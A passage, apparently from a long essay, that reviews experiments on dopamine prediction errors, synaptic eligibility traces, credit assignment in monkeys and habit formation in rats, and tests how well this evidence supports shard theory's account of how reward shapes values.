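Researchers have also tested whether the dopamine burst at a learned cue can drive new learning. They trained rats to associate a light with food, then played a new tone before the light without giving any food. Rats normally start going to the food port when they hear the tone, because the light has become a reinforcer. When a laser silenced the rats' dopamine neurons as the light came on, they learned this response much less. The same silencing did not stop the light from blocking learning about other cues, so the rats evidently still expected food when they saw it. As the TD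 account requires, the silencing impaired only the light's ability to reinforce new learning.

### Measurements in people

There is much less direct evidence from humans, because measuring dopamine quickly requires an electrode deep in the brain. *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports on three patients having surgery for a tremor that probably does not involve the dopamine system. The surgeons placed a carbon-fibre electrode in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, that measured dopamine every 100 milliseconds while the patients made choices that won or lost them money.

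Across all trials, dopamine did not reliably differ between outcomes that were better than expected and those that were worse. It did differ when Sands and colleagues looked only at trials where the patients could win money, and the difference appeared within 300 milliseconds. On trials where the patients could lose money, the standard TD model did not fit. A model that learned about rewards and punishments separately fit better. It also better explained the choices of 42 healthy adults who did the same task without electrodes.

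These results show that the human striatum can produce a signal like the one in monkeys. But the statistical tests treat hundreds of trials from three people as separate data points, so they are weak evidence about people in general. The reward is still interesting for shard theory because no inborn circuit detects a dollar, so the patients' dopamine was responding to a learned reinforcer. The juice story leaves out the complication that losses are treated separately, because it includes no bad outcomes for the baby.

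### A circuit that computes the error

Until recently, nobody knew how the brain could subtract one prediction from the next. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) offer an answer for mice in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from Uchida's group. They first used laser stimulation in place of natural reward. Five mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of trials a laser then activated the dopamine fibres in a small part of the nucleus accumbens. A second odour was never followed by the laser. Over many days, dopamine began to rise when the mice smelled the first odour and to dip when the laser didn't follow it.

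The striatum's D1 neurons, which carry one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, also responded more and more strongly to the odour that predicted stimulation, much as *V* rises during learning. Neurons with the other type of receptor did not change in this way.

Campbell and colleagues then activated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had learned nothing about odours. They used seven patterns of laser pulses, including steady trains of different lengths and strengths, one that gradually sped up and one that slowed down. Dopamine neurons fired more when the input from D1 neurons rose sharply and less when it stopped. The dopamine neurons seemed to add the most recent input and subtract the input from slightly earlier, which is roughly what the TD formula does. Because the mice were untrained, the subtraction seems to be part of the circuit they are born with.

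The fit extends to a detail that a simple measure of change would miss. When time is continuous, the TD error (leaving out *r*) is

d*V*/d*t* + ln(γ) × *V*

When value is constant, the first term is zero. But ln(γ) is negative whenever γ is below 1, so the error should settle slightly below zero, and further below when value is higher. Dopamine did settle below its baseline during long trains of pulses, and it sank further when the pulses came faster.

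Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second from these responses. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away would be worth about 0.2% of an immediate one, and a child's trip to the kitchen for juice can take more than ten seconds. Other estimates are higher, including one of about 0.9 from another laboratory, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that different neurons discount at different rates. If 0.53 is typical, though, stored values of this kind can explain why a baby reaches for a pouch in front of it, but not much of what it does for later rewards.

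The signals the mice learned in the odour experiment were also small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. This may be because the stimulation was confined to one small area on one side of the brain, or because natural rewards supply something the stimulation lacked. To test whether the circuit matters in ordinary learning, Campbell and colleagues trained mice with water and then silenced the same part of the striatum with a drug. Dopamine responses to the water-predicting odour shrank and responses to predicted water grew, while responses to unpredicted water did not change. This is what should happen if the mice's brains had lost part of their prediction.

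*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) includes other researchers' reactions to the study. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham wanted to see whether stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices and not only its facial movements. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton called the study beautiful but noted that nobody knows how the brain determines a reward's value. The TD formula takes *r* as given, so we cannot use it to identify which inborn signals might make a friend's company rewarding. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors or even on dopamine.

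### Learning by looking back

The main rival to the TD account is ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), a model that Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022. On this view, dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the brain to look back for its cause. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. The person thinks back, picks out the restaurant as a likely cause and avoids it in future.

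The calculation starts by comparing how often a cue came before a reward with how often the cue occurs in general. If music was playing before eight out of ten drinks of juice, but it plays 80% of the time anyway, the music gets no credit. A pouch that came before nearly every drink and is otherwise rare gets a lot of credit. The brain can then turn this backward-looking association into a prediction that juice is likely when a pouch appears.

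Jeong and colleagues compared ANCCR with a standard TD model in 11 experiments, and The Transmitter reports that ANCCR predicted dopamine better in all of them. For example, when mice repeatedly received sugar at unpredictable moments, the TD model predicted that their dopamine response would shrink, but it grew. Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon, replied that his group could explain most of the data with other versions of TD learning, though he had not published that work at the time. TD models are so flexible that it is unclear whether experiments could refute them as a family.

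Namboodiri also thinks it is unrealistic for the brain to track the time since every cue that might later matter, as TD learning requires. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) raises a similar concern and proposes a different model, in which the brain learns to represent the intervals.

### How often rewards come

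The most striking evidence for ANCCR is about timing. It comes from experiments on 101 mice that Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues published in 2026, and that Dolan (2026) describes in *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*. The researchers played thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water, either once every 60 seconds or once every 600 seconds. The mice that waited ten times as long learned in about one-tenth as many trials, so both groups needed about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern and appeared a few trials before the mice began to lick in anticipation.

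Whether the gap was between tones or between rewards also mattered. In one version, the tone sounded every 60 seconds but sugar followed it only 10 to 50% of the time. These mice needed far fewer rewards than mice that got sugar every time before their dopamine responded to the tone. Burke and colleagues found the same proportional relationship when they paired a tone with a mild shock, but not when mice waited an hour between rewards.

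In the TD rule, this means that the learning rate α rises in proportion to the time between rewards. The standard models that Burke and colleagues simulated did not produce this result, while ANCCR predicted it before the experiment, which counts in its favour. But a TD learner whose α varied in the same way would also learn in one-tenth as many trials, so the finding is stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors.

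Given this finding, shard theorists can't safely judge a value's strength by counting the rewards that reinforced it. A child who drinks juice six times in an hour could learn as much about the juice pouch as one who drinks it sixty times in the same period. The relationship fails in mice when rewards are an hour apart, so it would be rash to extend it to weekly visits from a grandparent.

Uchida makes several objections to ANCCR in The Transmitter. He argues that TD learning works backwards too, since it uses each error to correct the values of earlier situations. It also uses memory efficiently, which is why a TD program could play backgammon at a human level on the computers of the early 1990s. When his group simulated its teleport experiment with the ANCCR code, the simulated dopamine signal lacked the brief rises and falls that the group had measured in mice. Jeong and colleagues maintain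 that their model does reproduce the teleport results. Uchida also points out that dopamine dips further when a 90% likely reward is omitted than when a 10% likely one is. ANCCR can reproduce this pattern only with extra assumptions, which he calls somewhat arbitrary.

Namboodiri told Mesa that the D1 circuit does not entirely rule out ANCCR, because his model also calculates a difference in value between the current state and the previous one. That is a fair point, but it also shows that the two accounts have more in common than their descriptions suggest.

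### Dopamine ramps

Another difficulty for the TD account is that dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it knows well. Researchers first reported these ramps in 2013, and some took them as a sign that dopamine represents value or drives motivation, which it may also do. In a simple TD learner, a stable ramp should be impossible. If a rat gets a large error just before it reaches the food, that error raises the value of the places before it, so the final approach is less of a surprise next time. After enough practice, the errors should disappear along the whole path.

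Defenders of the prediction-error account have found ways to explain dopamine ramps. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, a study of mice navigating in virtual reality, interprets both short bursts and ramps as prediction errors. Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, and his colleagues have proposed that an animal's uncertainty about where it is distorts its value estimates and leaves a permanent prediction error. Namboodiri objects in The Transmitter that this explanation needs a separate system to correct the distorted estimates, and so loses the simplicity that made the TD account attractive.

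In 2026 modellers proposed a different solution, in which the brain has two estimates of value. One is a stored or "cached" value that it updates slowly through TD learning. The other is a value it infers from its world model, for instance by combining what it knows about the reward at a goal with its distance from the goal. The error becomes

δ = *r* + γ*V*(mixed, next) − *V*(cached, now)

where the mixed value is a blend of the inferred and cached estimates. Imagine a rat that has just discovered food at the end of a track. Its cached values are still close to zero, but it can infer values of, say, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for three places on the way. If the blend is half and half and γ is close to 1, the errors on entering those places are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which is a ramp. As the cached values catch up with the inferred ones, the ramp should fade.

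Ramps do fade in mice that run the same track many times, but they persisted for eight days in an experiment where a steadily changing tone signalled how close the reward was. In that experiment, ramps appeared only when trials were about 8 seconds apart, not 55, which the two-value model does not obviously explain. So far the modellers have fitted their model to other people's data. They predict that silencing the connection from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons will make ramps vanish, but nobody seems to have tried this yet.

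The model would help shard theory explain how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, a problem that *Shard Theory: An Overview* leaves open. If inferred values reach the dopamine neurons, what a person understands can affect what their brain strengthens. The evidence comes from rodents running towards food, so it is only a first step towards explaining adult judgement.

### Surprise and the growth of values

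Shard theory's assumption that the brain does reinforcement learning does not depend on which account is correct. In both, a reward changes how the brain responds to the events before it, and dopamine is central to that change. The laser experiments are strong evidence for this in rodents.

The dopamine findings do not support the simple version of the mechanism, in which every reward strengthens whatever preceded it. On the standard account, a child's tenth pouch of juice at the kitchen table adds almost nothing to the pouch's value because the child already expects the juice. Reducing that value would take a negative prediction error, meaning a reward smaller than expected. A pouch that turns up somewhere unexpected could still increase the value. Values should therefore grow quickly at first, level off as rewards become familiar, and grow again in new settings. By the same reasoning, a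 twenty-year friendship would not keep getting stronger just because every meeting is pleasant.

Blocking is a more direct problem for the thirty-second rule in *Shard Theory: An Overview*. Suppose the manufacturer adds a cartoon rabbit to a pouch that the child already associates with juice. The rabbit should gain value with every drink under that rule, since the child sees it just before the sugar arrives, but it should gain almost none under the TD rule, because the pouch already predicts the juice. The rats in the blocking experiment behaved much more as the TD rule predicts.

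In practice, the errors may never quite reach zero. Luke Coddington of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that dopamine responses to reward usually remain significant even when an animal largely expects it. He and Joshua Dudman think dopamine sets the rate of learning instead of signalling an error. If they are right, a familiar reward could keep building a value slowly for a long time.

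Pope and Turner could accept most of this by saying that their reward signal is the prediction error. But then the signal would not come only from inborn circuits. The sugar detector would supply one part, and the child's learned prediction would supply the other.

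## What the teaching signal strengthens

A prediction error can trigger learning at the right moment, but it doesn't identify what the brain should learn. Just before the baby tastes the juice, it may be reaching for the pouch, kicking its legs and listening to a dog bark. Dopamine fibres branch so widely that a single burst reaches connections involved in all three. For reward to strengthen the thoughts and decisions that produced it, as shard theory requires, some other process has to pick them out.

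### Tagged connections

In the leading proposal, this selection happens at the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) describe the proposed mechanism in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*. When one neuron sends a signal and the receiving neuron is active at about the same time, the synapse between them enters a temporary chemical state, called a tag or eligibility trace. The tag does not change the synapse's strength and soon fades. If dopamine arrives before the tag has gone, the synapse becomes stronger. Synapses without a tag receive the same dopamine but do not change.

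In its simplest form, the rule has two equations:

d*e*/d*t* = η*xy* − *e*/τ

d*w*/d*t* = *e* × *M*

The tag is *e*, and *x* and *y* are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons. Because the first equation multiplies *x* by *y*, the tag grows only when both neurons are active. The constant η sets how fast it grows, and τ sets how long it lasts. In the second equation, *w* is the strength of the synapse and *M* is how far dopamine is above or below its usual level. At the usual level, *M* is zero and *w* doesn't change. A dip in dopamine makes *M* negative, which weakens a tagged synapse.

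If the baby's reach tags a synapse and τ is one second, 37% of the tag remains after one second and less than 1% after five. A burst of dopamine one second after the reach would therefore strengthen the synapse about 55 times as much as the same burst five seconds after the reach.

In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Yagishita and colleagues measured the real window in slices of mouse brain. They used light to separately control two inputs to neurons in the striatum, one that released dopamine and one that released glutamate, the chemical with which neurons in the cortex excite other cells. They then measured dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where a neuron receives many of its signals. A spine grows as its synapse strengthens. Dopamine made the spines grow only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate.

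Chemistry inside the receiving neuron sets the limits of this window. Spine growth depends on the enzyme protein kinase A, which the messenger molecule cyclic AMP switches on. In the neuron's thin outer branches, other enzymes destroy cyclic AMP so fast that protein kinase A becomes active only when dopamine arrives within the window. In the simple equations, dopamine is most effective immediately after the activity, but at the real synapse it must arrive after a short gap.

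*Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) specifies that the effect occurs in D1 neurons after the sending and receiving cells have both fired. D1 neurons are also the type whose responses grew when mice learned that an odour predicted dopamine stimulation.

A two-second window is long enough if a baby grabs a pouch and drinks from it straight away. It is much shorter than the thirty seconds that *Shard Theory: An Overview* suggests, and too short for a decision to walk to the kitchen. Learned reinforcers could account for part of the delay, because opening the fridge and seeing the pouch can each produce a dopamine burst. A child might also keep the plan in mind, so that the synapses involved are still active, or have only just stopped, when the juice arrives. Either would let reward strengthen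 an earlier decision, but the spine experiment tested neither.

Gerstner and colleagues also review evidence for similar tags in the cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. This helps shard theory, because abstract thought depends heavily on the cortex. But they note that the signal that changes a tagged synapse could be one of several chemicals besides dopamine, and that it could mark surprise or novelty instead of reward.

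### Giving credit to the right choice

A tag depends on when a synapse was active, not on whether its activity helped cause the reward. If the dog barks as the baby reaches, synapses that respond to barking may also be tagged. *Shard Theory: An Overview* expects the effects of such coincidences to cancel out over many occasions. An experiment on monkeys with brain damage suggests how well an animal can learn this way.

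Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, tested six macaques before and after three of them had surgery to remove much of the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. On each trial, a monkey touched one of three pictures on a screen and sometimes received a reward. Each picture's chance of reward drifted over a 300-trial session, and about halfway through, a different picture became the best choice.

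After surgery, the three monkeys still found the best picture at the start of a session about as quickly as the others, but they did badly after the switch. Walton and colleagues found that they changed pictures between 1.6 and 4.7 times as often as before the operation, so they were not stuck on their earlier choice. Neuroscientists had often explained failures after a switch by saying that animals with this damage cannot abandon an old choice or don't respond to missing rewards.

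Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage were changing their choices because rewards were strengthening the wrong ones. When a healthy monkey had chosen one picture many times and was then rewarded for trying a new one, it became more likely to choose the new picture again. A monkey with orbitofrontal damage became more likely to return to the old picture, especially if it had been choosing that picture for a long time. Credit also spread forwards in time. A reward for the old picture made these monkeys more likely to stay with whichever picture they tried next. Rewards did not make them more likely to choose a picture they had not touched recently, so they were not simply choosing at random.

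Healthy monkeys also spread credit to neighbouring choices, but their much stronger tendency to link each reward to the choice that had earned it usually hid the effect. Walton and colleagues conclude that monkeys have at least two ways of learning from reward. One is precise and depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. The other strengthens whatever the animal chose around the time of the reward. The second resembles the crude rule in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, and it works well enough when an animal keeps making the same choice but badly when it mixes its choices. Even when the odds never changed, monkeys with orbitofrontal damage were slow to find the best picture if rewards were scarce enough to make them try all three.

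The result comes from only three monkeys with brain damage, and the surgeons removed the tissue by suction, which can also cut nerve fibres passing through from elsewhere. Peter Rudebeck and colleagues reported in 2013 that monkeys coped normally with such switches after damage that spared those fibres. The responsible area may therefore be near the orbitofrontal cortex rather than within it. *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex* (Stolyarova, 2018) reviews evidence that several frontal areas contribute to credit assignment. This uncertainty about location doesn't affect the behavioural finding that precise credit and spreading credit can occur separately.

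Brain imaging in people suggests that the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex helps link rewards to the choices that earned them. In *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, the participants whose responses in this area to rewards they had earned were strongest were the least likely to credit those rewards to the wrong choice. In a second experiment, participants were told whether a reward depended on their current choice or their previous one. The same reward had opposite effects on the area's signal in the two cases.

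This would help explain how adults get better at learning from their mistakes. If instructions can change which choice gets the credit, then a person's understanding can influence credit assignment. Someone who works out that a harsh remark last week caused today's quarrel might learn from the quarrel not to make such remarks. But the choices in the experiment were only seconds apart, and nobody has shown that the same process works over a week.

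### Dopamine and the world model

In Pope and Turner's account, prediction builds the world model and reward builds the values that act on it. If dopamine helped build only values, it should have no part in learning that one neutral event follows another.

Psychologists study that kind of learning with a procedure called sensory preconditioning. A rat repeatedly experiences one cue, A, followed by another, X, without any reward. The experimenters then give the rat food after X. If the rat later checks the food cup when A comes on, it must have learned in the first stage that A leads to X, because A was never followed by food.

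In 2017 researchers combined this procedure with blocking to test the role of dopamine. Once rats had learned that A leads to X, the researchers presented A with a new cue, C, followed by X. Rats would normally learn little about C because A already predicted X, so blocking occurs even when there is no reward to predict. But in 18 rats, a laser activated dopamine neurons for two seconds as X began. After the researchers later paired X with sugar pellets, these rats went to the food cup when C appeared alone. They went less often for a control cue that had the same history except that the laser had come on two to three minutes after X.

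The laser could not have reinforced the movement towards the food cup, because the rats had no reason to make that movement when the laser was on. The researchers also checked what the rats expected from C. They gave five rats the pellets and then made them feel sick straight away, and they made another five feel sick about six hours before giving them the pellets. The first five lost their appetite for pellets and also checked the cup less when C came on. The dopamine burst seems to have taught the rats that C leads to X, which they later connected with the pellets, rather than giving C a general attraction of its own.

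A second experiment tested whether this kind of learning normally needs dopamine. The first experiment left this uncertain because its artificial bursts lasted longer than natural ones, and dopamine neurons respond less to neutral events than to unexpected rewards. When a laser silenced dopamine neurons between two neutral cues, rats learned less about the connection between the cues.

Two other studies support this. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in two parts of the rat striatum and found that it followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, gave rats drugs that block dopamine receptors before pairing two neutral cues.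 When one cue later came to predict a mild shock, the treated rats were less afraid of the other cue than untreated rats were. The drugs acted on the whole brain, so this is weaker evidence about dopamine bursts, but it shows that the effect is not limited to food.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes a more demanding test. Rats usually respond more to a preconditioned cue after several pairings with a second cue, but less after a great many. If dopamine adds value, extra dopamine bursts should keep increasing the response. If it strengthens knowledge of the sequence, extra bursts should act like extra pairings and make the response decline sooner. The results supported the second prediction.

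*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews such studies in rats and humans and concludes that dopamine carries information beyond overall value. Schoenbaum also co-authored the rat recording study by Costa and colleagues, so the review is not independent of it. Defenders of the prediction-error account don't reject the findings. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the original theory is probably too simple and tries to extend it to dopamine responses to sights, sounds and movements. One extension treats dopamine as a signal of errors in predicting many features of an event, including reward.

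Pope and Turner can still distinguish learning that one event follows another from coming to want something, because they never claimed that each depended on a different chemical. But the findings make the laser experiments harder to interpret. When Steinberg and colleagues triggered a dopamine burst as rats received sugar they already expected, the rats later went to the port when a light came on. The burst may have given the light a value, or it may have taught the rats that the light goes with sugar, which they already wanted. Reward would have built a new value only in the first case. To tell the two apart, experimenters would have to reduce the rats' appetite for sugar and see whether they still went to the port when the light came on.

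Reward can also act as information. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, mice made a choice that led them to one of two further ports, where they might find reward. A natural reward changed what they chose next, but an artificial dopamine burst in its place did not have the same effect. In another setting, the same mice would poke their noses into a port to receive the burst, so it was not too weak. The proposed explanation is that the mice used reward as evidence of which port was currently giving reward. Similarly, someone who finds a shop open on a Sunday may go back the next Sunday without valuing the shop any more than before.

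### Learning by repetition

Some dopamine signals seem to strengthen actions whether or not those actions bring reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found one in the tail (the rearmost part) of the striatum. They trained thirsty mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of overlapping tones and then go to a port on the left or right. The side with water depended on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Mice that lost the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly and never became as accurate as the control mice. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply this region had much the same effect.

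Greenstreet and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor to compare dopamine in the tail of the striatum with dopamine in its lower front part. In the front, dopamine rose with reward and dipped when reward didn't come, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail, dopamine hardly responded to reward. It rose when the mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, and this rise shrank as the mouse became familiar with the task.

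They think this is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it had predicted that action. For example, if a completed action counts as 1, a mouse that turns left half the time after a certain sound has a prediction of 0.5, so a left turn produces an error of 0.5. When it turns left 95% of the time, the error is 0.05. The calculation doesn't include the value of the water.

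Several results fit this idea. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum was lower when a mouse repeated the choice it had made the last time it heard the same sound. When Greenstreet and colleagues replaced a familiar sound with white noise, dopamine rose again, even though the mice were making a familiar movement. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change the dopamine response. The amount of practice explained more of the decline in dopamine than changes in how fast or how sharply the mice turned did.

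To test whether the signal causes learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used a laser to release dopamine in the tail as mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make that choice when they heard similar sounds. The laser didn't push them to one side on the trials when it was on, so it affected learning rather than movement. Releasing the dopamine later, when the mice found out whether they had won water, had no such effect. The mice also didn't seek out a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests it wasn't rewarding.

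A computer model helps explain what such a system could be for. A simulated learner that used only action prediction errors failed the task because it began by choosing at random and kept repeating those choices. A learner that used reward prediction errors succeeded, and one that used both learned faster. Reward first made the correct choice more common, and repetition then strengthened it. In real mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but it consistently affected choices once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

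The tail may also have other functions. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as loud sounds and puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in some of the same mice and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may be responsible. Their model of the main task events explained only about 5.5% of the variation in the tail recordings, compared with 31% in the front of the striatum.

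Repetition is a problem for the claim that reward builds every influence on a person's decisions. If humans have the same system, someone who always sits in the same chair could become more inclined to sit there without any further reward. By Pope and Turner's broad definition, that inclination is a value. They could reply that the person first chose the chair for its comfort, just as the mice first chose a side to get water. Reward would still have started the process, but the inclination would be stronger than a count of the rewards would suggest. Such influences may also last long after the rewards stop. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys retain associations stored in the corresponding part of their brains for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

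### Whether reward can strengthen a thought

The experiments so far mostly measure movements, such as a nose poke or a left turn. Shard theory depends on reward strengthening activity inside the brain even when no particular movement accompanies it. Vivek Athalye and colleagues tested something close to this in 2018. They recorded neurons in the motor cortex of mice and set up a computer to stimulate the animals' dopamine neurons whenever a chosen pattern of activity appeared. The mice came to produce that pattern more often.

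This is direct evidence that dopamine can reinforce a pattern of brain activity chosen by an experimenter. But the motor cortex controls movement, so even a pattern that doesn't visibly move a limb may be closer to preparing an action than to holding an opinion. The experimenters also delivered dopamine immediately, which avoids the difficulty of linking it to something the mouse did much earlier.

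Decoded neurofeedback allows a similar test in people. In a 2011 study by Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues, volunteers in a brain scanner tried to make a disc grow larger, and earned more money the larger it became. They didn't know that its size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern produced by stripes at a certain angle. They learned to enlarge the disc, and afterwards they were better at recognising stripes at that angle, although they had not seen any during training.

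The volunteers had therefore changed activity in their own brains without knowing what they were changing. That activity is closer to a thought than anything in the mouse experiments, but the change is harder to attribute to reinforcement. The disc gave the volunteers information as well as the promise of money, so they could have tried different mental strategies and kept those that seemed to work. The scanner also didn't measure dopamine. And perceiving tilted stripes is simple, and involves a part of the brain whose organisation scientists understand unusually well.

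There is still a good anatomical reason to extend the mechanism to more abstract thoughts. The striatum receives inputs from the frontal areas that people use for planning. If a plan to visit a friend activates some of those inputs, dopamine could strengthen them by the same chemistry that strengthens inputs from the motor cortex. This would make the plan, or others like it, more likely to be chosen in future.

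The claim that reward strengthens the computations behind a decision to be kind is an extrapolation. Nobody has identified the synapses involved in such a decision, shown that they carry tags when a reward arrives, and then made such decisions more common by releasing dopamine. In rodents, researchers have shown that dopamine strengthens recently active synapses and reinforces both movements and simple patterns of cortical activity. Even in those cases, reward strengthens the responsible computations only if the brain also works out which activity was responsible. Otherwise, reward can strengthen a choice that didn't produce it, as in the monkeys with orbitofrontal damage.

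## Habits and goal-directed actions

In the juice story, the baby's early grabbing rule and the older child's planned trip to the kitchen belong to the same shard. Psychologists would call the early rule a habit, an action that a situation triggers regardless of its outcome's current value. They would call the trip to the kitchen a goal-directed action, because it depends on the child knowing that the trip leads to juice and wanting juice at the time.

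Suppose the child drinks some juice, comes down with a stomach bug and can't stand the taste afterwards. If habit controls the child's behaviour, the child should still grab the next pouch, since nothing has weakened the connection between seeing a pouch and reaching for it. If the child consults a world model, the trips to the kitchen should stop straight away, without the child needing a disappointing trip first. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe the same disagreement between two early theories of animal learning. In Edward Thorndike's theory, reward stamps in a response to a situation. In Edward Tolman's theory, the animal learns what its action leads to, so its behaviour should change if the outcome loses its value or stops depending on the action.

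### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested these predictions on hungry rats. The rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. Adams and Dickinson then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused it. This was the earned pellet for one group and the free pellet for the other. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced no food. The rats that had learned to refuse the earned pellet pressed less than the rats that had learned to refuse the free one.

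Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a familiar food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have remembered which pellet the lever used to produce. This procedure, outcome devaluation, has been the standard test for goal-directed action since.

In a later experiment, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) measured how devaluation affects each action in a sequence (*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). They taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The rats then had a single half-hour session in which the sequence earned sugar water. Immediately afterwards, eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.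 The other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the nausea with the sugar water.

The two groups had worked at similar rates during the session, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had felt sick straight away performed the first action as often as the others but the second clearly less often.

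In another experiment, every rat felt sick straight after the sugar, but only half tasted it again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action some way before the reward depends on how the animal has experienced the outcome. A rat that has been ill once has to drink the sugar again to learn that it now dislikes it. They attribute the drop in the second action to a separate process, in which cues close to the reward influence behaviour directly.

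This result fits shard theory's account of planning. If reward builds a learned response to the thought of juice, that response should stay favourable until the child tastes juice again, even if the child has already been ill. But the evidence is mixed, because in the early 1990s Robert Rescorla found that after one bout of illness, rats performed the action that had earned the food paired with it less often, even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food, so their actions were closer to the reward.

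### Making the action pointless

Experimenters can also test Tolman's theory by leaving the food as attractive as ever and removing its dependence on the action. They call this contingency degradation. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then starts to deliver free pellets, also with a 5% chance, in each second without a press. The difference that pressing makes is

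Δ*P* = *P*(pellet given a press) − *P*(pellet given no press)

and it falls from 0.05 to zero. Pellets still follow presses as often as they did before, so a rule that strengthens whatever preceded reward would keep the rat pressing. A rat that tracks the consequences of pressing should slow down.

Hammond reported in 1980 that rats do slow down under conditions like these. However, free pellets also make the cage itself a good predictor of food. As in blocking, a pellet the rat already expects produces little prediction error, so pressing could weaken even if the rat knew nothing about the consequences of pressing. Devaluation is the cleaner test because the experimenter measures the change before the rat has any new experience of pressing.

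### What turns an action into a habit

Several earlier attempts to show a devaluation effect had failed. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, attribute these failures to how the rats earned their food. In the failed experiments, rats worked on an interval schedule, in which food becomes available again only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson's rats worked on a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food.

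On a ratio schedule, the rate of reward *Y* rises in direct proportion to the rate of pressing *B*:

*Y* = *nB*

where *n* is the chance that a press pays off. On an interval schedule the rate of reward levels off, and a widely used formula is

*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

where *t* sets the average wait and *a* depends on the experiment. If *n* is 0.1, a rat that speeds up from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its food from two pellets a minute to four. If *t* is one minute and *a* is 1, the same effort raises its food only from about 0.95 pellets a minute to 0.98. A rat on an interval schedule therefore gets little evidence that pressing more brings more food.

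In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared rats trained on ratio and interval schedules. In one comparison, they matched the probability that a press would produce food, and in another, the rate at which food arrived. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on ratio schedules. Interval schedules don't always produce habits, though. Rats that learned to press two levers for two different foods remained goal-directed on interval schedules, even when tested with only one lever.

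Dickinson argued in 1985 that the type of training matters more to habit formation than the amount. In his view, long training produces habits because an animal that always presses a lever at the same high rate no longer experiences what happens when it presses less.

*Shard Theory: An Overview* says the theory aims to explain how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that learners acquire. These experiments study that relationship, but the founding post does not predict their results. Two rats can press the same kind of lever and receive pellets at the same rate, yet only one will press less when the pellets lose their appeal.

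Some trained behaviour looks just like the baby's early rule. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* learned which lever to press for each stimulus. In a test without food, they pressed the correct lever far more than the other, and an aversion to the sugar pellets made no difference. Once the pellets came back, the rats with the aversion pressed less.

The kind of food can also affect whether a habit forms. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, five rats that worked for sugar water became less sensitive to devaluation than five that worked for grain pellets, although both groups had pressed the lever at similar rates during training. The groups were small, so the result needs repeating, but it is another reason not to predict habits from the number of rewards.

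### Two parts of the striatum

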